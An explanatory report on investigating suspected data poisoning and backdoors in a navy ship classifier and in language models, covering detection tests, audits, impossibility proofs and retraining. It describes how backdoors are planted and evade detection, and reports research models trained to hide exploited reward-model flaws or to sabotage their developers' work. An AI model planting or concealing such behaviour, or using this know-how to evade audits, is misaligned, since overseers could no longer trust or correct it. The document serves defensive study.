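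CodeTracer searches for training examples that resemble the bad output, which works when the poisoned examples contain the planted behaviour. It would probably miss the indirect poisoning that Bouaziz and colleagues demonstrated, in which the secret the model learns never appears in the training text. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could also mislead the investigation by reporting an invented bad suggestion, and they recommend that a person review the reports.

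A related method applies to *federated learning*, in which several parties, such as allied navies, train one model together without sharing their data. Each party trains on its own pictures and sends the resulting changes in the weights to a central server. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024), the server saves some of these changes. When someone finds a misclassified input, the server estimates how much each party contributed to the error and identifies the suspect parties. Jia and colleagues also found that Poison Forensics worked less well on ordinary datasets with unbalanced classes. Ship photographs are likely to be unbalanced, since fishing boats far outnumber submarine tenders.

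### Starting from the cause instead of the output

All these methods start from a known bad output and work back to its cause. The navy's engineers know about the 2,000 altered images, but they can't use these methods yet because nobody has reported an error by the model, such as a misread ship.

Li and colleagues tested a way around this problem. They gave Δ-Influence a training image that they knew was poisoned, instead of a misread picture, and had it look for the others. In one collection poisoned with Witches' Brew, it found 8.4% of the poisoned images, and the attack still succeeded every time after retraining without the flagged images. In the other, it found 84.0%, more than it had found from a misread picture, and the attack no longer worked after retraining.

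One study concluded that a poisoned training image is an unreliable starting point for finding the others. The poisoned images change the model together, so any two of them are linked more weakly to each other than the whole set is to the picture they affect. The study found that the approach does work when the poisoned images carry the same pattern that the attacker will later use as a trigger, but an investigator usually doesn't know beforehand whether they do.

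Even when it works, this only finds more altered images, and the navy wants to know which outputs those images changed. The engineers can use the influence formula for that too, because it links a training example to an output and they can start from either one. They could take thousands of pictures from the commander's waters, add up the influence of the 2,000 altered images on the model's answer to each, and look first at the pictures with the largest totals.

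Shan, Li, Gao and their respective colleagues did not test this use, so its success rate is unknown. The engineers can only rank pictures they have, and if none of them contains the trigger, the totals will not reveal it. Each score is also an estimate that assumes a tiny change to the training set, so it may be inaccurate for a change of 2,000 images. The ranking could still help testers decide where to look first, but low totals would not prove that the model is safe.

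If testers do find a suspicious output, tracing its source becomes much easier than in the published experiments, because engineers could test whether the 2,000 images, as a group, support the wrong answer instead of searching the whole dataset. Shan and colleagues suggest that their tool can also help decide whether an error came from poisoning at all.

### The ship case when the engineers know which images changed

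Suppose the labelling tool kept a complete log and the navy has a backup from before the intruder could have had access. By the end of the first day, the engineers know that the account made its changes over twelve days in March. They also compare hashes and confirm that no other image differs from the backup.

The engineers process the originals in the usual way and compare them with the altered versions. In 1,700 images only the crop has changed, and the labels are right. In the other 300, all from the same harbour, somebody relabelled one class of submarine tender as a tanker. The training records show that the model the commander wants was trained in April on all 2,000 images. An older version, from February, was trained without them, so the engineers can use it as a reference model.

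It looks as though somebody wanted to hide the tender, but a labeller who honestly mistook the tenders for tankers would have left the same records. The 1,700 crops might also matter more than they seem to. The engineers use the second day to rank pictures by influence, and they give the testers a list that starts with tenders in that harbour. They can tell the commander what changed, when, and in which models, but they still can't tell her whether the model misreads tenders.

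### The ship case when the engineers know only the time window

Now suppose the security team finds that a stranger had the contractor's password for six weeks. The labelling tool has overwritten its logs, and nobody knows which images changed.

The engineers first check which images the account was allowed to edit, since any of those could have been altered. That could be only the contractor's own batch of 30,000 or all 200,000. A backup from before the six weeks would let them list the changes within hours, as in the first version of the case, though they might never learn who made each one.

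Without a backup, investigators could try detectors that don't need an example of the model's bad output. Li and colleagues tested two older ones, which look for training images that the model represents in an unusual way. The detectors flagged between 35% and 100% of the poisoned images, but at most 3.6% of the images they flagged were poisoned. Even at that rate, finding all 2,000 altered images would mean flagging more than 55,000. Ten people, each checking one image every ten seconds, would need about 15 hours. They would catch many of the false labels but would probably miss faint changes to the pixels.

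The engineers can infer little about the intruder's aim because they have no changes to sort. The storage server may have logged which files the account opened, and if the intruder looked only at tenders, that would be a clue to their aim. The engineers also have to find out whether the password gave access to anything besides the labelling tool, such as the training code.

The dates still help to show which models could be affected. Any model whose training run read its data before the six weeks began is free of this tampering, and every later one is suspect. If the commander's model is one of the later ones, the testers will have to start without knowing which class of ship to try first.

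## What can behavioural testing establish about the model?

Behavioural testing means giving the model inputs and checking its outputs, without looking at its weights. The navy's testers need only a copy of the model and suitable pictures, so they can start on the first day, while others are still working through the login records. The conclusions they can draw depend on how many pictures they use and which ones.

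### What a run without errors proves

If testers run 3,000 pictures of hostile ships through the model and it labels none of them civilian, the true error rate may still be above zero, because a rare error may not appear in 3,000 tries. The testers can calculate how high the rate could be before seeing no errors would be surprising.

Call the true error rate p. The chance that the model gets one picture right is 1 − p, and the chance that it gets n independent pictures right is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the testers count anything with less than a 5% chance as surprising, the highest rate that fits a clean run is the p that solves:

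(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. For 3,000 pictures, the bound is 0.1%. If the model mislabelled hostile ships more often than that, the testers would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing an error. The probability that the model is sound is a different figure, because it also depends on how likely the tampering was to do harm. A single error among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

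The bound assumes that the tests are independent. If the 3,000 pictures are video frames of only 30 ships, and the model tends to get a given ship either always right or always wrong, the testers have effectively run closer to 30 tests, and the bound is about 10%.

The bound is also much weaker for rare classes. If a test of 10,000 pictures includes only 20 submarine tenders, a model that identifies all 20 correctly could still have an error rate of up to about 14% on tenders.

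### Why a clean run does not rule out a backdoor

The rule of three applies only to inputs like those in the test. With a backdoor, an enemy can decide which ships carry the trigger, so the pictures at sea may differ from the test pictures in exactly the feature that matters. If q is the share of pictures that contain the trigger, the model's overall error rate is:

(1 − q) × (error rate without the trigger) + q × (error rate with the trigger)

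If no test picture contains the trigger, q is zero and the second part is too, however high the error rate with the trigger is. A model with a perfect backdoor and a model with none would then pass the test equally often. Testing the model on three million ordinary pictures instead of 3,000 would tighten the bound on ordinary errors but would give no information about any backdoor. At sea, however, the enemy could put the trigger on every ship it wanted to hide.

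Tests can reveal a trigger that appears in the test pictures by chance. If one hostile ship in 1,000 carried it, 3,000 pictures of hostile ships would have a 95% chance of including at least one with the trigger. But the testers would see perhaps one to three errors, which they might dismiss as ordinary mistakes.

The testers could try to find the trigger by guessing. Suppose a headquarters has a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and the trigger is an unknown phrase of five tokens. The number of possible phrases is:

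50,000⁵ ≈ 3 × 10²³

Trying every possible phrase at a million phrases a second would take about ten billion years. In 72 hours, the testers would try roughly one phrase in every 1.2 trillion.

If the backdoor is as exact as those in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, even a near miss gives the testers no hint about what to try next. A looser trigger is easier to find. If one phrase in a million worked, testing about three million random phrases would give a 95% chance of finding one, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three. The testers would still have to recognise the planted behaviour, and a slightly insecure line of code is much harder to notice than gibberish.

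Guessing a trigger is no easier with images. A patch of ten by ten pixels, each black or white, has about 10³⁰ possible patterns, and the attacker can also choose its size, colour and position. An expert committee judged it "intractable to test against all possible triggers" in the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study on testing AI for the US Air Force. Searches that use the model's weights have more information to work with, but they require access to those weights as well as the ability to run the model.

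### Comparing the suspect model with a clean one

The testers can also give the same pictures to the suspect model and a reference model and see where the answers differ. The pictures don't need labels, so the testers can use everything the navy's sensors recorded in the commander's waters last month. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational testing of AI systems, calls this technique *differential testing* and defines it as treating inconsistencies between similar implementations as signs of faulty behaviour.

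However, two clean models also disagree on some inputs. Researchers call the share of inputs on which two models disagree *predictive churn*, and it can be high even when the models are similarly accurate. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of one model with 90% accuracy and another with 91%. They disagree on 1% of inputs if the second model makes only mistakes that the first also makes, and on 19% if they never make mistakes on the same inputs.

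Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, measured churn between image classifiers trained with the same data and method, except for chance factors such as the starting weights and the order of the images. They trained ten models on each of several standard image datasets.

| Picture collection | Average accuracy | Disagreement between two runs | Disagreement on pictures that one run got right |
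|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.0% | 5.7% | 2.6% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 15.2% | 5.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.3% | 26.8% | 11.4% |

The runs' accuracy on ImageNet varied by only about 0.1 percentage points, but any two runs disagreed on roughly one picture in seven.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues then fixed the starting weights and the order of the images in a smaller experiment. Churn fell to zero on ordinary processors but was still 3.7% on graphics processors, which most teams use for training, because they do not repeat a long calculation in exactly the same way. The navy therefore can't expect to check its model by training again on the original images and looking for identical weights.

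Churn can be substantial when the training data also differs. In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) trained ten models on each of nine chemistry datasets, mostly of molecules, drawing a new random sample from the same pool for each model. The training sets had between 304 and 4,658 examples. Two models' accuracy differed by an average of 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the dataset, but they disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of predictions. The navy has 200,000 images, so resampling would probably affect its model less. But its clean February model was trained without whatever legitimate pictures the engineers added before April, and those pictures will cause some of its disagreement with the April model.

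The comparison therefore needs a baseline. The engineers can train several clean models, measure how often they disagree with one another, and check whether the suspect model disagrees with them more often. If the backup survives, the best training set for the clean models is the April one with the original images restored, because the clean models would then differ from the suspect model only through the tampering and chance. Several training runs may not fit into 72 hours, in which case the engineers have to use the February model and a rougher baseline.

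Even with a good baseline, the total number of disagreements can hide a targeted change, just as an overall accuracy score can. Suppose two clean ship models disagree on 570 of 10,000 pictures, about as often as the CIFAR-10 models did. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the number of disagreements typically varied by about 18 per 10,000 pictures. Misreading all 20 tenders would add at most 20 disagreements, which is close to that normal variation.

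As with accuracy, the testers should count disagreements separately for each class. Two clean models might disagree with each other on one or two of the 20 tenders, while the suspect model might disagree with both on all 20 and call every one a tanker. The testers should focus on pictures where all the clean models agree and only the suspect model differs. Ordinary churn tends to affect the same unstable inputs each time. Prastalo and Jablonka found that one extra training run was enough to rank inputs by instability, and that the top 30% contained 58% to 100% of the predictions that changed in later retraining. A disagreement outside that group is therefore more suspicious.

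The reference model must be free of the tampering being tested for. If the engineers fine-tuned both models from the same tampered base model, both may have the same backdoor and give the same wrong answer. The comparison will also fail to reveal a backdoor if none of the pictures contains its trigger, because the two models will behave alike.

### Testing for the attack that intelligence suggests

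Testing becomes much easier if the navy knows something about the attacker's aim. Suppose the navy receives intelligence that a rival wants to move a submarine tender through the commander's waters unnoticed. The testers can collect every available picture of tenders and digitally add possible triggers, such as deck markings, flags, awnings or certain kinds of light.

Testers who suspect a specific trigger can check it with very few tests if it works reliably. The backdoor in the malware experiment that Hoffman cites worked 97% of the time, and two tests would both miss a trigger that reliable less than once in 1,000 times. With ten pictures per candidate, testers could check 3,000 candidates with 30,000 pictures. Less reliable triggers take more tests. The rare-character trigger that Hu and colleagues planted in their largest agents worked on only 10.5% of requests, so a tester would need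 about 27 requests, each with 32 attempts, for a 95% chance of seeing it work once. Digital edits also have to closely resemble the real markings, because a model that ignores a pasted marking might still respond to paint on a wet deck.

The attacker's aim also affects which tests are worth running. IAPS regards a systematic political slant as the least worrying form of subversion in language models because standard evaluations detect it fairly easily. Ordinary accuracy scores are usually enough to detect sabotage, but testing for a suspected backdoor requires inputs that contain the candidate triggers.

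Testers who look only for the attack they expect may miss the real one if the intelligence is wrong or the relabelled tenders are a decoy. Similarly, the National Academies committee found that researchers design defences for AI systems to stop known attacks, and that these defences do not work against novel ones.

Passing the test for the expected attack can raise the probability of an unexpected one. Suppose the engineers think there is a 60% chance that someone planted an attack involving tenders, a 20% chance of some other attack, and a 20% chance that the tampering had no effect. They then test tenders thoroughly enough to rule out the first possibility. The other two were equally likely, so each now has a probability of 50%. The chance that the model is unharmed has risen from 20% to 50%, but so has the chance of an attack that nobody has tested for. The testers should therefore reserve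 some of their time for other classes of ship, other places and randomly chosen pictures.

### What US defence guidance asks of testers

The National Academies committee expected ordinary tests to catch general damage but not backdoors, which it considered "particularly insidious", especially when planted without changing any labels. Its main answer was strict access controls to keep attackers away from the data. It also recommended monitoring models in service for falling performance, and wanted testers to check the monitors by simulating a backdoor attack. Such a monitor may not notice a backdoor that hides one ship. The committee also warned that an enemy who alters the test data can leave important situations untested. Most of this advice is about preventing tampering, so it is less useful to a navy whose data an intruder has already changed.

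The US military has since written its own guidance. According to slides on the Pentagon's testing policy by CSIAC (2025), a US defence information centre for cybersecurity, instructions and manuals set out what testers must do, while guidebooks advise them how to do it.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) belongs to the second group. According to the guidebook, traditional comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components. It gives reasons such as unpredictable outputs, sensitivity to small changes in the input and the complicated way outputs depend on training data, all of which make it hard to generalise from particular tests.

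*DoD Manual 5000.101*, binding since December 2024, requires testers to keep an independent test set that shares no examples with the training data and to withhold it from the developers. Such a set would be very useful to the navy, because a contractor's labelling account should have had no access to it. Tests of whether a system can survive attack must include data poisoning, and test plans must allow for poisoning that pushes the system outside its expected limits. Testers must also consider that several training runs on the same data can produce different models, which is the reason for a churn baseline. The manual does not set a number of triggers to try or a detection rate to reach. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), so it would cover a ship classifier but not a headquarters' language model.

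The Department of War's manual *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation*, in effect since February 2026, covers cyber testing of all the Pentagon's systems, including those without AI. Test teams must be independent of the developers, use current threat intelligence, and test a system before every decision to authorise its use. Before the tests, experts may also hunt for malicious code, backdoors and signs of earlier intrusions, but this is optional. "Backdoors" here probably means hidden ways into software, since the word appears beside malicious code. A search for those would not find a backdoor that a model had learned from its training data.

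A requirement to test for poisoning does not give testers a reliable way to do so. *Army eyes artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning assurance* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) reported that in March 2026 the US Army was asking companies to help develop technology to protect its AI systems from data poisoning and other attacks.

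## Can examining the model's internals show whether it was changed?

Engineers who have a model's weights can calculate how each small change to a picture would alter the model's answer, and use the results to guide their search for a trigger. They can also study the model's intermediate calculations or compare its weights with those of other models. The navy has the weights of its ship classifier, so it can try all of these methods.

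IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, spent several years on this problem in its TrojAI programme, which started in 2020. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes a series of contests run with NIST. In most rounds, the organisers ran the teams' detectors on a mixture of clean and backdoored models. The rounds began with image classifiers and moved on to text, object detection, malware analysis and, in 2024, large language models. The detectors had to work on finished models, because organisations often get models from others and can't see the training data. The navy is in a better position because it has its dataset and knows that someone altered the data.

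### Searching for a trigger

*Trigger reconstruction* works backwards from the model to an input feature that could set off a backdoor. Reese and colleagues cite Neural Cleanse, an early method for image classifiers. It needs the weights and some clean pictures, but no training data. The engineers pick an answer, such as "tanker", and look for the smallest patch that makes the model give that answer to every picture. They minimise this sum:

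(average loss when the label is "tanker" and the picture is x′) + λ × (size of m)

x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × p

x is a clean picture and p is the pattern on the patch. The mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how much the pattern replaces the original picture. λ sets the penalty for a larger patch. The computer follows the gradient, as in training, but adjusts m and p instead of the weights.

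The engineers then repeat the search for every class. A large enough patch will always work, because a picture of a tanker could cover the whole frigate. If "tanker" needs a far smaller patch than the other classes do, the model probably has a shortcut to that answer. With ten classes of ship this takes ten searches, or ninety if the trigger might work only on ships of one class, such as tenders.

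Reese and colleagues call trigger reconstruction computationally intensive but arguably the most successful approach in the contests, especially as the models grew. It has several weaknesses.

Some backdoors respond to something that occurs naturally in a picture, such as a red car, instead of an added patch. An attacker can plant one by changing only the labels on training images. The search above is designed to find patches, so it would probably miss the navy's trigger if that trigger is evening light.

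Clean models also have shortcuts, which can cause false alarms. A model trained mostly on images of cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognize cows, and TrojAI's researchers found that an attacker can sometimes exploit such "natural trojans" as if someone had planted them. The navy can run the same search on its clean February model, and if the same patch causes errors in both models, the tampering is probably not the cause.

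The search may also find a different trigger from the one the attacker planted. Souly and colleagues found that similar-looking phrases did not set off their backdoors, but in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), other words worked as well as the original triggers. A substitute is enough to warn of a backdoor, but it doesn't tell the commander which markings to look for at sea.

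Complicated triggers are harder to recover. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, planted backdoors that required between one and ten phrases to appear together. He used an existing reconstruction tool to propose likely inputs, recorded which ones set off the backdoor, and trained a second model to recognise them. With one or two phrases, this worked as well as knowing the true rule. With three to eight, it needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten, most runs failed.

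### Classifiers trained on other models

Another approach is to train an ordinary classifier to recognize backdoored models. Engineers train many models, some clean and some backdoored, and turn each one's weights into a list of summary numbers. The classifier learns which patterns in those numbers go with a backdoor, and the engineers then apply it to the suspect model. This last step is fast and requires no pictures.

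Building the collection is slow. If the navy's model took ten hours to train on one machine, training two hundred such models would take 2,000 machine-hours, or about 28 machines running for the whole 72 hours. An organisation would therefore have to build the collection in advance.

TrojAI found that weight-based methods worked best on small models when a reference set was available. In large models, the traces of a backdoor became statistically insignificant. Detectors also transferred poorly between domains, and adapting a technique from images to text took significant work. The TrojAI report's executive summary gives no overall detection rate for any method. Such a rate would be hard to interpret because it would depend on which backdoors the organisers chose to plant. A classifier's results similarly depend on which kinds of tampering its makers thought to include in its training data.

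### Probes of internal activations

As a model processes an input, it computes intermediate numbers called *activations*. An *activation probe* is a small classifier that takes those numbers as input. To build one, engineers collect inputs with and without some feature, record the activations, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. They need the model's weights and examples of both groups, but a simple probe takes only minutes to train.

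*LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, examined language models of 1 and 8 billion weights in which a fixed trigger switched English text to French or German. The researchers used *sparse autoencoders*, networks that re-express a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the language switch.

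The Inria researchers knew the trigger, so they could collect prompts containing it. The navy's engineers have no such examples unless some of the altered images contain the trigger or a search to reconstruct it produces a candidate. The near-perfect separation in the Inria experiment therefore doesn't show how often a probe would find an unknown backdoor.

### Getting a language model to repeat its poisoned text

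Language models memorise some of their training text, which can include poisoned text. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to scan language models for backdoors. The scanner makes the model generate text and collects recurring strings as candidate triggers. It ranks the candidates by how they affect the model's output probabilities and its attention (the part of the network that weighs earlier words against each other). Then it compares the model's answers with and without each candidate. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) sets the goal of detecting backdoors without assuming anything about the trigger or the planted behaviour.

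The scanner flagged 36 of the 41 models (88%) that had learned to give a fixed response and none of the 13 clean ones, AI News reported in *Microsoft unveils method detect sleeper agent backdoors*. With only 13 clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%, by the reasoning behind the rule of three.

The published scanner did worse in later tests. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, ran it on four models with explicit triggers, using 510 different generation settings for each. It detected two of them, and in those two the true trigger appeared in more than half of the generated texts. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. The researchers generated 512 texts from that model, and only one was related to the backdoor. That text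 would not have triggered it. When the trigger is a manner of speaking, the model may have no fixed phrase to repeat.

This approach could help a headquarters with a suspect language model, but it doesn't apply to the navy's classifier, which outputs only the names of ship types.

### When a whole task sets off the behaviour

Some poisoning uses no trigger phrase. An attacker can poison examples of one task, such as writing verse, so that the fine-tuned model inserts a chosen word into its verses and otherwise behaves normally. The scanner flagged none of the 18 models that Sun and colleagues had poisoned this way.

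Localize-and-Detect first finds the affected task and then looks for the planted content. It needs access to both the base model and the fine-tuned one, including the probabilities each gives to its most likely next tokens, but not to their weights.

First, the auditor gives the base and fine-tuned models the same prompts from 141 tasks and measures how far their next-token probabilities differ. For the three tasks with the largest average difference, the auditor then draws 90 responses per task from each model and looks for words or short phrases that occur in the fine-tuned model's responses but in none of the base model's. If one turns up in at least 60% of responses, the method reports poisoning. Generating 90 responses from the fine-tuned model took a little over two minutes on one graphics processor.

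Sun and colleagues poisoned 108 copies of a model with 8 billion weights. The attack succeeded in 53 of them, meaning the planted content appeared in at least 60% of responses on the affected task. The method named the correct task for 45 of those 53 and for 56 of all 108. It falsely flagged one of 30 clean models, because fine-tuning had taught that model to keep writing "make sure".

When the researchers skipped the first step and searched all 141 tasks for planted content, they wrongly flagged 21 of the 30 clean models, because searching more tasks gave innocent phrases more chances to recur. The method also depends on having the affected task on the list. With that task removed, it passed 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. In another test, it missed an attack that rotated the planted content through five aliases.

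Sun and colleagues also tested whether examining the models' internals would help. Comparing next-token probabilities put the affected task in the top three for 73 of the 108 models, while comparing activations from the end of the network did so for only 25 or 29, depending on the type of activation. Adding clean fine-tuned models as a reference raised the count to all 108. But in three matched pairs, the strongest such signal also ranked the task first in the clean model, so it was detecting fine-tuning on the task whether or not the model had been poisoned. A related method for spotting individual responses with planted content did barely better than chance.

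A headquarters could use this approach fairly easily because it knows which tasks its staff give the model and can put them all on the list.

### What auditors found with and without the training data

In 2025, Anthropic ran a blind test of whole audits, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model on invented documents about *reward models*, the programs that grade answers during training. The documents listed 52 supposed flaws in these programs, such as giving higher grades to recipes with chocolate. The researchers trained the model to exploit 47 of the flaws, and it exploited the other five as well. They also trained it to conceal this when questioned.

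Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

| Team | Access | Hours until the team found the cause | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, no sparse autoencoders | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Queries only | Not found after more than 14 | More than 70 |

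Each team's hours are counted until it found the invented documents, which made up 0.01% of a sample of 4.5 million texts. Team 1 found them by looking at which sparse-autoencoder features were active on a prompt about "potentially concerning behaviors", then at the training texts that activated those features. Team 3 had access to the weights but only queried the model. It got the model to produce phrases such as "reward model" and was about to search the data for them when a coincidence involving an invented person's name led it to the documents.

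Access to the training data probably explains more of the difference between Team 4 and the other teams than access to the weights does. Marks and colleagues found that Team 1 could have used a simple search of the data by meaning instead of sparse autoencoders, though the search did not work for every prompt on which the autoencoders did. They also warn that the documents stated the flaws outright, which may have made the game unrealistically easy for teams with the data. Four teams of different sizes and backgrounds are too few for firm comparisons, and a false-alarm rate can't be estimated from the game because its only model had a defect.

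In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two benign ones. A researcher working with an automated auditing agent sorted all five correctly within two hours, using only the models' behaviour. The agent's summaries and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. Individual transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, but averaging over about 2,100 transcripts hid it. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide, so the result is weak evidence about how well this would work against a careful attacker.

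### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better engineering cannot remove all the limits. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a malicious trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the size of the problem. The trainer keeps a secret key, and anyone with the key can change the model's answer to any input by altering the input slightly.

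Write h for an honestly trained model and h′ for a backdoored one. The backdoor is *undetectable* if, for every efficient test T,

| P(T flags h′) − P(T flags h) | is negligible

In other words, every efficient test flags backdoored and clean models at practically the same rate. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this in two settings.

In the first case, the tester can only query the model. The trainer adds a hidden check for a digital signature, a code that proves a message came from the holder of a key. This works on any model as long as nobody can forge the signatures. Comparing the model with a clean reference doesn't help, because finding even one input on which the two differ is infeasible.

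In the second setting, the tester sees everything, including the weights and the training data. The trainer follows the agreed method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that start training. The proof covers two simple kinds of model: one that fits weights to a set of random wave functions, and networks with a single layer between input and output. For the first kind, it assumes that certain lattice problems are hard, and for the second, that finding a hidden cluster in a random graph is hard. Most researchers believe these assumptions, but nobody has proved them. It is not known whether the construction extends to large networks trained in the ordinary way.

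The theorem rules out any general test that could clear every model from an untrusted trainer. It doesn't show that poisoned data can produce an undetectable backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that poisoned data can't, since statistical defences have found traces of it.

Kaneko has since proved a related limit on attackers who work only through false labels. Suppose an attacker adds 300 falsely labelled examples, and training then produces a backdoor that responds reliably to new triggers. The training program has learned the trigger rule from those examples, so a defender with 300 examples of the same kind can run the same program and learn the rule equally well. An attacker therefore can't use false labels alone to plant a rule that is too hard for anyone to learn from examples.

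His experiments on four language models fit the argument. When the trigger depended on one secret position in a list of 16 numbers, the planted backdoors distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstruction reached 85% to 93%. When the trigger depended on a secret combination of all 16, both scored about 50%, no better than guessing.

But the defender needs examples of the trigger, and Kaneko's proof doesn't supply them. In the first version of the ship case, the engineers may already have them, because the log and backup identify all 300 relabelled tenders. In the second version they don't, because they have no list of changes. The proof also doesn't cover attacks that use carefully altered pictures, such as Witches' Brew.

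The engineers should therefore find out early whether the intruder could reach the training code. If the contractor's account could only edit images and labels, the theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues gives little reason to think a backdoor would be undetectable. A clean test result is weaker evidence against tampering if the intruder could also change the random numbers or the weights.

### What a clean result is worth

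Suppose the engineers read the records and estimate a 30% chance of a backdoor. They then run a test that falsely flags 5% of clean models, and it finds nothing. These numbers are invented.

Imagine 1,000 models in the same position, 300 with a backdoor and 700 without. The test passes 665 of the 700 clean ones. If its detection rate is 80%, it also passes 60 of the backdoored ones. So 725 models pass, and 60 of them, or about 8%, have a backdoor. If the detection rate is only 30%, the test passes 210 backdoored models, and about 24% of those that pass have one. As a formula, with d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate:

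P(backdoor, given a clean result) = 0.3 × (1 − d) / [0.3 × (1 − d) + 0.7 × (1 − f)]

| Detection rate | Chance of a backdoor after a clean result | Chance of a backdoor after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8% | 87% |
| 30% | 24% | 72% |
| 5% | 30% | 30% |

The last row shows the situation the theorem describes. The test flags backdoored and clean models equally often, so its result doesn't change the probability that the model is backdoored. Whether 8% or 24% is low enough to justify using the model depends on how much harm an error would do and how good the fallback is.

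The navy usually won't know which row applies to its case. Published detection rates come from attacks that researchers chose, and the intruder may have used a different one. The Microsoft scanner's 88% detection rate came from models with a trigger and a fixed response, but it found none of 18 cases of poisoning tied to a task. If the navy's test did as badly against the intruder's attack, a clean result would leave the chance of a backdoor at about 31%.

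The engineers can allow for this by averaging the test's detection rates across kinds of backdoor. Suppose any backdoor is equally likely to be of a familiar kind, which the test catches 80% of the time, or an unfamiliar kind, which it catches 10% of the time. The average detection rate is then 45%, and after a clean result there is still a 20% chance of a backdoor. More than four fifths of that chance comes from the unfamiliar kind, so running the same test again would be a poor use of time.

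A second test helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first test's. If it had the same 80% and 5% rates, and its errors were independent of the first test's, it would cut the 8% to about 2%. But a patch search and a classifier trained on models with patch triggers would both tend to miss a trigger such as evening light, so clean results from both might be little better evidence than a clean result from one.

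The engineers can estimate the test's detection rate themselves by planting backdoors in spare copies of the model and counting how many the test flags. If it flags eight out of ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%, and this estimate applies only to the kinds of backdoor they planted.

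## Can the system be restored when the effect is still unknown?

The engineers can undo the tampering without finding out what it did to the April model, either by going back to weights that the altered images never influenced or by training new ones. They still need to know which images changed, when the changes began and whether the intruder could alter anything else. Repairing the April model takes less computing, but then the engineers need evidence that the repair worked, which is about as hard to get as evidence that the model was sound in the first place.

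### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

Rolling back means loading weights that the engineers saved before the tampering. Training programs usually shuffle the images and go through the whole set many times. A checkpoint from a tenth of the way through the first pass has already been trained on about 200 of the 2,000 altered images, and every checkpoint after the first pass has been trained on all of them. The engineers therefore can't use the April run's checkpoints and have to go back to the February model. If the altered images had entered only at the fine-tuning stage, the engineers could have kept the base model and repeated just that stage.

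Loading the February model takes minutes, and it passed its tests in February. The remaining doubt is mostly about when the intruder got the password. If they had it in January, the February model is suspect too.

The February model also wasn't trained on any data the navy added later. Suppose that in March the engineers added images from a new infrared camera and images of a rival's new class of frigate. The February model has no category for that frigate, so it will misclassify it, possibly with high confidence. By restoring that model, the commander would replace a possible blind spot for tenders with a certain one for the new frigate. The known gap is easier to manage, though, because the training records list what the engineers added, and an analyst can check those ships by eye.

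### Retraining without the suspect data

Retraining repeats the original procedure on data that the engineers trust. If the navy has a backup from before the intruder's first login, training on it removes every later alteration, including any that nobody noticed. The backup also keeps the original versions of the altered pictures. If the engineers instead deleted the 2,000 altered images, the training set would lose 300 pictures of tenders from one harbour, and the model might then misread tenders there.

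Without a backup, the engineers can remove only the alterations they have found, and that may achieve nothing. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, planted a backdoor in small image classifiers by adding a white patch and a false label to 1% of the training images. They then deleted a random share of the altered images and retrained from scratch. Retraining brought no improvement until they had deleted at least 80% of the altered images. If the navy found 80% of its 2,000 altered images, 400 would remain, or 0.2% of the dataset. Goel and colleagues saw similar trends when they altered only 0.2% of the data.

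Retraining worked better when the tampering swapped the labels of half the pictures in two classes, such as cats and dogs. The model then improved steadily as more of the false labels were found. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, explain such differences by how much the altered pictures have in common. A few leftover pictures with the same patch and the same false label are enough to teach the model again to give that label to every picture with the patch. A leftover picture with a random wrong label has little effect on how the model labels other pictures.

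Deleting part of the planted data can make the model worse. Di, Douglas and colleagues (2023) describe *camouflaged* poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples that together barely affect the model's answers. When someone removes a chosen part of them, the rest take effect. In their scenario the attacker asks for the removal, but an investigator with an incomplete list of the planted examples might trigger the attack by accident.

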